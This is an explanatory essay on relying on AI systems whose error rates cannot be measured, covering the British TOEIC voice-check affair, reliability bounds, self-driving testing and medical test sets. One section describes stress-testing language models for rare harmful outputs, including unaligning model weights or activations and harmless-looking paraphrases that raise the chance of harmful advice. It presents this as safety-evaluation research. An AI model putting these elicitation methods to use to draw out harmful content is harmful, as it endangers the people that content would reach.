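# Delegating High-Stakes Decisions to AI Systems Whose Error Rates Cannot Be Measured

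## What an error rate is, and when it counts as unmeasured

AI systems now make or shape decisions about medical treatment, driving, insurance claims and public benefits. The obvious way to judge such a system is by its error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong. Often nobody knows the error rate for the conditions in which people use the system, and sometimes nobody could measure it. People then have to decide whether to rely on the system anyway. A British immigration dispute that began in 2014 and is still in the courts involves most of these difficulties.

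### The English-test affair

From 2011 most foreign students had to pass an approved English test to get a British visa. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates at two test centres. The exam was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS to review its recordings. ETS used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice under more than one name, and two trained listeners then checked each match.

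According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. The listeners confirmed 58% of those matches and had at least some doubt about the rest. Of the tests taken in the UK, ETS classed 33,663 as "invalid", meaning that it saw clear evidence of a stand-in, and 22,476 as "questionable", for instance because many other results from the same centre were invalid. It cleared 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, where it could identify them, and told them to leave at once. By March 2019 at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the country, 2,468 of them by force, though some of the others may have gone for unrelated reasons.

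There was fraud on a large scale, and by 2019 the courts had convicted 25 people of organising it. But nobody knew how many of the 33,663 invalid results belonged to honest candidates. ETS had never used voice recognition on this exam before, and it ran no pilot and no control group. Five civil servants flew to the United States to look at the process, but none had any expertise in the technology. The Home Office had been cancelling visas for two years before it commissioned an expert estimate of the errors in 2016. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *English language tests for overseas students* (2019), concluded that the department had "rushed to penalise students" and had made no effort to find the wrongly accused.

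The courts have viewed the evidence more favourably. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, thought it only just strong enough to require an answer from the accused. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal found it "amply sufficient", accepted that 1% or possibly 3% of the matches might be false, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure. The Upper Tribunal (2024) kept to that view in a later case, and the Home Office's instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), still treat the voice check as accurate. In June 2026 the High Court ruled in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), a damages claim by three men. Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the claimants, reports in *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* that the judge barred the department from repeating the accusation against the two men whom a tribunal had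 already cleared. That ruling rested on the finality of judgments and does not settle how accurate the check is. The 1% and 3% figures remain experts' estimates, and nobody has measured the rate.

### An average over cases

An error rate is an average, so it depends on which cases go into it. The ones that matter are the target population: the cases on which people will actually use the system, in the proportions in which they will arise. The rate also depends on the label, the correct answer for each case, which may come from an outcome, a test or an expert's judgement. And it depends on how heavily each mistake counts. In symbols, the average loss is

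R = E[c(d(X), Y)]

where X is a case drawn at random from the target population, d(X) is the system's decision on that case, Y is the label, c is the cost of making that decision when the label is Y, and E stands for the average. If every wrong decision costs 1 and every right one costs 0, R is simply the share of decisions that are wrong, which is the ordinary meaning of "error rate".

A more recent case, involving a different English test, shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. Between August 2023 and September 2025, the automated marking of IELTS, which many visa applicants take, had two technical faults. Camden (2026), in *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder*, reports that the exam body found marking errors in 93,865 of almost 7.8 million tests, or 1.2%. Counting only the tests where the candidate's result changed gives about 63,000, or 0.8%. Counting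 only those where the candidate moved to a different level of the European language scale gives 2,740, or about one test in 2,800. The exam body identified four cases in which the faults affected somebody's eligibility for a visa. Dividing four by 7.8 million would give a meaningless rate, because only some of the tests were taken for a British visa.

### What a flag means

A decision can be wrong in two ways. In the visa case, a false positive is an honest test that ETS marked invalid, and a false negative is a stand-in's test that ETS did not catch. The two errors do unequal harm. An honest student could lose a visa, the course fees and their reputation, while a missed cheat kept a visa they should not have had. The Upper Tribunal expected a substantial number of false negatives but set them aside, which was reasonable because only accused people were before it. Anyone deciding whether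 to adopt the check would have needed both error rates.

The false positive rate is the share of honest tests that the check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent tests that it misses. An accused student would want to know how often a flag is wrong, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all tests that are fraudulent. Suppose a check flags 1% of honest tests and catches 90% of fraudulent ones (both figures are invented), and 10,000 people take the exam.

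| Base rate of fraud | Fraudulent tests flagged | Honest tests flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Error rate over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,400 | 40 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% | 1.1% |

The check is the same in every row. As fraud gets rarer, the overall error rate falls because there are fewer stand-ins to miss, but a flag becomes almost useless as evidence against the person flagged.

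The tribunal reasoned along these lines, without the arithmetic. It held that proof of widespread fraud changes the starting point, so that the accusation against any one person is that he or she was "one of the large number who certainly did cheat". This logic is sound, but it is hard to know which base rate to use. The rate must have been very high at New London College, where ETS cancelled every result and a jury convicted some of the organisers. Across Britain, the National Audit Office found only 26 centres, out of about 96, where more than 60% of tests were invalid. Outside the centres that journalists filmed or investigators prosecuted, the evidence of how common cheating was seems to have come mostly from suspiciously high marks and from the voice check itself. It is partly circular to use the check's results as the base rate when weighing one of its matches.

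### Four states of knowledge

People call an error rate "unknown" in situations that have little in common. The best position to be in is to have estimated the rate from a random sample with labels. Imagine that in 2014 the Home Office had drawn 500 invalid results by lot, before cancelling anything, and had worked out for each one, from an interview, a fresh voice recording and the centre's papers, whether the candidate had sat the exam. If 15 had turned out honest, the estimate would have been 3%, and at the usual 95% level of confidence the true figure would have lain somewhere between about 2% and 5%. (How large such a sample has to be when errors are rare is a separate matter.)

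Sometimes people can only bound the rate. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost, up to September 2016, and in 17% of them, about 65 cases, the appellant had proved their innocence. If we accept the judges' findings as labels, there were at least 65 false accusations, or roughly 0.2% of the invalid results. This lower bound is approximate because some of those appellants may have held questionable certificates rather than invalid ones. There is no useful upper bound. People with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals by 2019, equivalent to 8% of all invalid results, but most appeals were on human rights grounds such as family life, so winning did not necessarily mean innocence, and people who left without appealing have no label.

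The Home Office has relied on an estimate that its expert, the forensic speech scientist Peter French, based on an assumption. He took a 2% error rate from a pilot that ETS had run on a different exam, assumed it applied to TOEIC, and argued that the human listeners must have reduced it to well below 1%, since they had rejected 42% of the software's matches. The National Audit Office said these assumptions may have been reasonable, but noted that neither French nor Philip Harrison, whom the National Union of Students had commissioned a year earlier, knew what software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed. Harrison, working with less information, had estimated the software's error rate at 1% to 20% and the listeners' at up to 30%. Confusingly, the tribunal in 2022 attributed the 1% to Harrison and the 3% to French.

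If the 2% figure held across all 66,471 tests, the software made about 1,330 mistakes. The listeners rejected 24,729 matches, so about 95% of the matches they rejected would have been correct. That could be true, since ETS told them to reject a match wherever they had any doubt. But a much higher error rate would explain the rejections equally well, and the experts had no data that could distinguish the two explanations. The table above also shows that a share of wrong flags from one exam does not carry over to another unless fraud is about equally common in both. French told the APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs that took up the students' case, that his figure held only if the results ETS had supplied were correct.

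The worst case is an error rate that the available kind of data cannot determine, no matter how much of it there is. When accused students got hold of their recordings, many heard somebody else's voice. French said that this had happened in at least eight of the ten court cases in which he had compared voices. The Home Office took it to mean that a stand-in had taken the test, while the students' lawyers argued that ETS or the test centre had attached the wrong file to the name. The recordings no longer carried their original time, date and place stamps, so they fit both explanations equally well, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. Settling the question would take a different kind of evidence, such as pictures from a cheap webcam on each test computer, which ETS did not have.

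The tribunal answered this with an argument from plausibility. ETS runs 50 million tests a year and depends on attributing them correctly, no expert could point to an actual mix-up, and a crooked centre had every reason to credit the stand-in's answers to the customer who had paid for them. The argument is fairly good and may be right about most of the people concerned. But the National Audit Office found about 6,000 people whom ETS had wrongly listed as British, and students told both the NAO and the MPs that their files placed them in a Leicester test centre when they had sat the exam in London. Those mistakes make it harder to assume that the rate of mix-ups was zero, though they do not prove that any recordings were matched to the wrong names, and the tribunal's argument includes no other estimate of that rate.

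Like "unknown", "cannot be measured" can mean several things. Measurement may be impossible in principle, because the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the right answer. It may be impossible before release, because the cases that matter will arise only once people use the system and adapt to it. Or it may be possible, but nobody has paid for it. The visa case began this way. ETS could have tried the software on recordings of known speakers. French told the MPs that the Home Office had called experts together in August 2014, that they had drawn up a long list of technical questions for ETS, and that he never received any answers. The department was also able to question people, since it invited 3,200 candidates to interviews over their questionable results. It estimated that it had spent £21 million on the affair by November 2017, and interviewing a few hundred more people, chosen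 at random from the invalid list, would have cost very little in comparison. Some of the opportunity has since been lost, because thousands of the people have left the country. If the original files with their time stamps no longer exist, the link between voice and candidate cannot be recovered.

### Opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot predict or check its decisions from its inner workings and so have to judge it by its results. Secrecy or complexity can make a system opaque. The ETS check was in effect secret, because neither expert could learn which program it used, but publishing the program might not have helped much. Speaker-matching software turns each voice into a set of measurements, here of the resonances of the vocal tract, and calculates how similar two sets are. Nobody could work out from the code how often it wrongly matches two people who have the same mother tongue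 and speak into similar headsets in the same room, so they would have to test it and count the errors. This is even more true of a neural network with billions of numerical settings that no person chose.

IELTS marking used a much simpler mechanism, a program that compares answers with a key. An engineer can establish by reading such a program, without running any trials, that a candidate's nationality cannot affect the mark. Once the exam body had found the faults (answer keys in the wrong order, and accents on letters that could cost a correct answer its mark), it could re-mark the tests and count the errors exactly. The errors still went on for two years, but the program's simplicity let people rule out some kinds of failure by inspection and trace the rest.

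That method can't be used on an opaque system unless explanations of the system's decisions make it possible, and researchers disagree about whether they can. That leaves the system's record on cases where somebody knows the right answer. In 2014, the voice check had no such record for this exam.

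## How much testing rare failures demand

Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out errors elsewhere, and how many could remain depends on the sample's size. Even if stand-ins had taken all 500 of the "invalid" English tests in the imagined sample, the Home Office could not have concluded that stand-ins took all 33,663. If 0.6% of the accusations, about 200, had been false, a sample of 500 would have missed all of them roughly one time in twenty.

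### The zero-failure bound

The 0.6% comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system is wrong on a share p of the target population, and a tester draws n cases independently. The system gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

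The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

| Cases tested, no errors | 95% upper bound | As a frequency | Errors this allows per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1 in 330,000 | 3 |

The 95% describes the test, in that a system with an error rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing a test of that size without a mistake. Turning this into a 95% probability that a particular system is below the bound requires an assumption about how likely good and bad systems were before the test, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

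A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6. One mistake during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. So a tester who planned 3,000 cases to show an error rate below one in 1,000, and then saw one error, would have needed about 4,700 cases with only that error.

The true error rate may be far below this upper bound. A system that has answered 10,000 cases correctly may be wrong once in 4,000 cases or once in 4 billion, and the result does not show which. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases. The calculation also assumes that the labels are right, that the cases come from the target population (the next section examines whether they do), and that the cases are independent. A thousand near-copies of one case provide little more evidence than one.

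### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers met this problem long before machine learning. The best-known requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it looks, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems that could fail.

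Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anybody could show that software meets such a target. They described an observer's belief about the failure rate before the test with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a memory of a failures in b hours. If the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

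R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer with no prior knowledge, they used a version equivalent to a = 1 and b = 0, so that R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand, and a 95% chance of lasting only about 53 more. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

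Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that total ignorance is an unrealistic assumption, since engineers usually know something about how a program was developed. So they worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer could reach that figure by starting with a belief that the chance is 46%, which passing the test would raise to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence would come from the earlier belief.

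They then looked for evidence that could justify such strong beliefs, and found little. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote helps less than one would hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product, which may not match the product or its surroundings. The aviation industry's software guidance already set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could show that a product met one, and prescribed good development practice instead.

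Airliners nevertheless fly very safely. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) calculated how many fatal accidents there would be if their software were only as reliable as testing could show. With one catastrophic failure per 10,000 hours in each system, 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, there would be 500,000 a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was around 40, from all causes. The software was far more reliable than tests had established, but people learned this from flights in service.

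Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testing would take. For a system that should fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, they expected a single copy to run for more than a million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

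Faults that cause frequent failures appear early in testing, so the faults left after repairs cause failures rarely and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how a program would improve as its faults were fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

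Butler and Finelli noted that testing time is much less of a problem for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. For a system that receives one input a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, they put the expected test time at 1.3 years. Many AI systems fit this description. A program that reads scans or assesses insurance claims, for example, can work through old files in bulk. The limit is then the supply of labels, because somebody has to establish whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes much longer than producing the answer.

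Many readers took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had given no such figure and that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". The limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how much testing people can pay for. Cheaper computers had moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible, although it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the checking of answers can be trusted. Requirements had also risen, and a proposed British reactor's protection system had to be a hundred times more reliable than the one specified for Sizewell B 20 years before.

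### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study used as its benchmark the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without killing anyone.

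A car can be safer than human drivers and still be likely to fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing by causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. A tester would have to record 96 deaths to bring that error down to 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes even more driving.

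| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

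Crashes and injuries are frequent enough to count in a feasible amount of driving. We can infer the death rate from them only if a machine's crashes are fatal about as often as a person's, and nobody knows that in advance either.

Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the figure "just silly" in December 2025 on a mailing list for safety engineers. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years, and the objection has gained force as commercial fleets such as Waymo's have grown. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was answering a different question. Kalra and Paddock had asked how anybody could justify letting a vehicle operate on a mass scale, and a fleet of 100,000 exists only after somebody has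 decided to allow it. Strigini compared the problem to certifying an airliner. The authorities can see from the statistics that most types have turned out safe, but at certification they have to judge whether the new type will be safe too.

Both are right, which leaves regulators in an awkward position. Large fleets do eventually provide enough evidence, but people on the road bear the risk until then. Even on Jones's figures, gathering that evidence takes 14 years, and no company will leave its software unchanged for that long.

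### Claiming more with a prior belief

Engineers usually know more about a car than its mileage. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that other knowledge without assuming it is more detailed than it is. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can defend.

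Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less: a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering target ε, and a floor below which no car's failure rate could go. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The method picks whichever of them gives the least confidence after the test. When there have been no deaths in n miles, the worst case puts probability θ exactly on the target and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

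θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues took p as the human death rate and set the target a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure in advance that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The distance depends heavily on θ. Putting other values of θ into the formula gives 273 million miles at even odds, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and zero at 95%.

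The saving of about 200 million miles therefore depends on being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest how somebody might justify that confidence. A car can have a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and does little except bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods and look up how often similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be faulty. This argument is reasonable for a car with a separate emergency stop, but it is hard to see what would justify similar confidence in a single neural network that reads scans or decides benefit claims without a simpler backup.

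The method also requires much more driving after failures. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, a car would need 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below human drivers', compared with about 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low.

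Conservative assumptions can still lead to optimistic conclusions. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior which is most pessimistic about one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, can be too optimistic about another, such as the expected failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) identifies a similar problem with incomplete data. It considers a safety monitor whose log records that the monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The paper's theorems show that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic compared with what a full record would support, even when the assessor uses the log conservatively.

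### Extrapolating from the tail

Language models offer a different way to avoid running so many tests. A model usually chooses its words at random from probabilities it computes, so the same query can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on another. An ordinary test records one answer per query and marks it good or bad, which leaves out how likely a bad answer was. Two queries that both got safe answers may have had very different chances of going wrong, such as one in a thousand and one in a trillion.

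In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, directly measure the probability that a given query produces a given kind of bad output, which they call the elicitation probability. They calculate it for every query in a test set, keep the ten highest values and convert each one, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

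Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (1 in 10^6) chance of producing a bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. The tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase will cut it by another third, so the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

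Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimate of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close in 72% of cases. They underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. In most of these experiments, they tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this took little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words.

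The forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the data and that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries. They did not study what happens when the second assumption fails, but they point out that attackers adapt to a model and users find new purposes for it.

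Later work has made the probabilities themselves easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testing one reply per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

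Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected the harmful replies and weighted each one by how much less likely it was in the original model. A reply that the altered model is a thousand times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples without a failure give only an upper bound of 0.6%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on artificial events whose true probabilities they could verify. For the rarest of these events in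 the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The gain is large, but it applies to one query at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes this from forecasting when failures will appear across many queries. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4, for example, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving harmful advice when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases. Even a very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the next user, and a developer still has to know what people will ask.

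These techniques also require access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognises bad outputs, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The techniques suit harmful instructions, which a judge can identify from the text alone, but help much less with a misread scan, because whether the reading is wrong depends on the patient's actual condition.

### When the software changes

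Every calculation so far assumes that people keep using the same system they tested, but AI developers often release new versions. The strict response is to count only the cases checked since the last change. A company that checks 10,000 decisions for each version could then never claim an error rate below about one in 3,300, however many years it kept checking.

The test record has to start again with each new version, even though a new version is usually meant to be an improvement and often is one. Littlewood and Strigini explained that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they could see no limit to how much worse a bad repair might make the software. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, which is the test that relying on the old record was supposed to avoid. An engineer can often argue that a small change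 to a bridge or an engine part will have a small effect, but there is no such guarantee for software, and retraining a neural network can change all of its numerical settings at once.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how doubt about a new version increases the testing it needs. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then installs a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it must drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it must drive 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed.

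Ignoring the old version and starting afresh would not let the new version reach the target in 69 million miles. The old version did so only because the assessor was already 90% sure that it was extremely safe. Nobody has made that argument for the new version, whose case rests entirely on being no worse than its predecessor. A very long record for the old version can even make the new version's safety harder to establish. The more miles the old version drives without a death, the more likely it becomes that it was exceptionally good, and the 20% doubt about whether the new one matches it becomes the main source of uncertainty.

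A developer can reduce the doubt by testing the new version on the old version's work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this for chatbots. Before release, the new model continues a random sample of real conversations, and the developer counts how often it misbehaves. Across 60 comparisons covering the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is impressive, though a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

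It is more informative to compare the simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation beat this forecast in only three of the nine cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. So the method seems most useful when an update has changed something substantial, which is when the old record is most misleading. However, the 3/n bound still applies to a sample of conversations, and a failure too rare to appear in the sample will go unnoticed.

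Bishop drew the opposite lesson from the fact that software changes. If engineers remove a fault after it causes a failure, they limit the damage it can do over the life of a fleet. Suppose there is one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of finding and repairing it after each failure, and one failure in a thousand leads to an accident. The expected totals are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each attempted repair. The calculation does not use the failure rate, so nobody needs to have measured it.

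This approach is attractive, but Bishop acknowledged that early users may face a much higher risk than the average over the fleet's lifetime. In his extended model, which lets the fleet keep flying while engineers work on a repair, he also assumes that repairs add no new faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought nobody could take that for granted. A neural network may have no single fault to remove. Developers can retrain it on the case it got wrong, but they then have a new version with a short record of its own.

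## What makes a test set representative

The bounds in the last section hold only if the test cases come from the target population. A test set is representative of a use when its error rate is a sound estimate of the error rate in that use. Representativeness therefore depends on the use as well as the cases, and nobody can establish it by inspecting the cases alone. The same thousand scans may be representative of one hospital's patients but not another's.

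Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that if a medical model does badly on another hospital's patients, that is a serious warning to anyone who wants to use it there. It matters less if doctors will use the model only where its developers built it, because they may see few patients of the kind it handles badly.

The surest way to get a representative test set is to draw cases at random from live use and label them carefully, but this isn't possible before release. Testers then tend to rely on size, diversity or difficulty, which are easier to see. A large test set gives a narrow range for the error rate, but that range may be centered on the wrong number. A diverse test set with equal numbers of patients from 50 countries would misrepresent a clinic where nearly all patients come from one country. A difficult test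 set usually, but not always, overstates how often the system will fail.

### Reweighting

Suppose a test has 900 easy cases, of which the system gets 1% wrong, and 100 hard cases, of which it gets 20% wrong. That is 29 errors in 1,000 cases, or 2.9%. If half the cases in actual use are hard, the error rate there is 10.5%, even though the system is the same and the tester counted correctly. A test a thousand times as large with the same mix would narrow the estimate to between 2.87% and 2.93%, which is still far below the 10.5% rate in use.

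A tester who knows the mix in use can correct for it:

R = Σ q_g r_g

Here q_g is group g's share of cases in use, r_g is the error rate within that group on the test, and the sum runs over all groups. This is the same as weighting each test case by its group's share of use divided by that group's share of the test. Each easy case then counts as 0.56 of a case (0.5/0.9), and each hard case counts as five (0.5/0.1).

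Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 20 errors in 100 hard cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate on hard cases is about 13% to 29%, and hard cases account for nearly all the errors after reweighting. The reweighted estimate of 10.5% therefore has a range of roughly 7% to 14%. A random sample of about 230 cases from live use would have been as precise. Reweighting also assumes that the hard cases in the test are as hard as those in use.

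Weighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the test. Suppose that 10% of the cases in use are of a third kind, and the rest are split equally between easy and hard. The weight for the third kind would be 0.1 divided by zero. Its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from about 9.5% to 19.5%, even before allowing for chance. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, describes a fracture detector trained on younger patients that raised many more false alarms on older patients.

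Azizmalayeri and colleagues used reweighting to find out why a model does worse in a new place. They predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure at five Dutch hospitals, building the model on four hospitals and testing it on the fifth, with each hospital taking a turn as the test site. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The model did worse at the outside hospital in four of the five rounds. When they reweighted the outside patients to resemble the original ones, the drop in performance shrank or vanished in three of those four rounds, so a different mix of patients explained most of the drop.

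The gap persisted at the remaining hospital. The model may have been worse than it looked, or similar patients may have faced different risks there. Chance could also have contributed, since only about 45 of that hospital's patients died.

### Where test sets go wrong

One common fault is in the sampling frame, the source from which testers draw their cases. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate: researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that the company based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later used the model. More encounters from the same source would still have included none from the other hospitals or from 2020.

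Convenience data, chosen because it already exists, can contain accidental clues to the diagnosis. If most of the patients with a disease attended one clinic and most of the healthy volunteers another, a model could score well by recognising the clinic. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) identifies this problem in a collection of walking measurements from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The clinics had used the same equipment and procedures, but site and diagnosis were so closely linked that accuracy on the pooled data could not show whether a model had detected the disease. The paper recommends first checking how well a model can predict the diagnosis from the site alone.

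Testers may also leave out cases that the system cannot handle. The second version of the Epic model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the company's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the alarm there to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% of all cases. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's scores, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on the alarm needs the lower figure.

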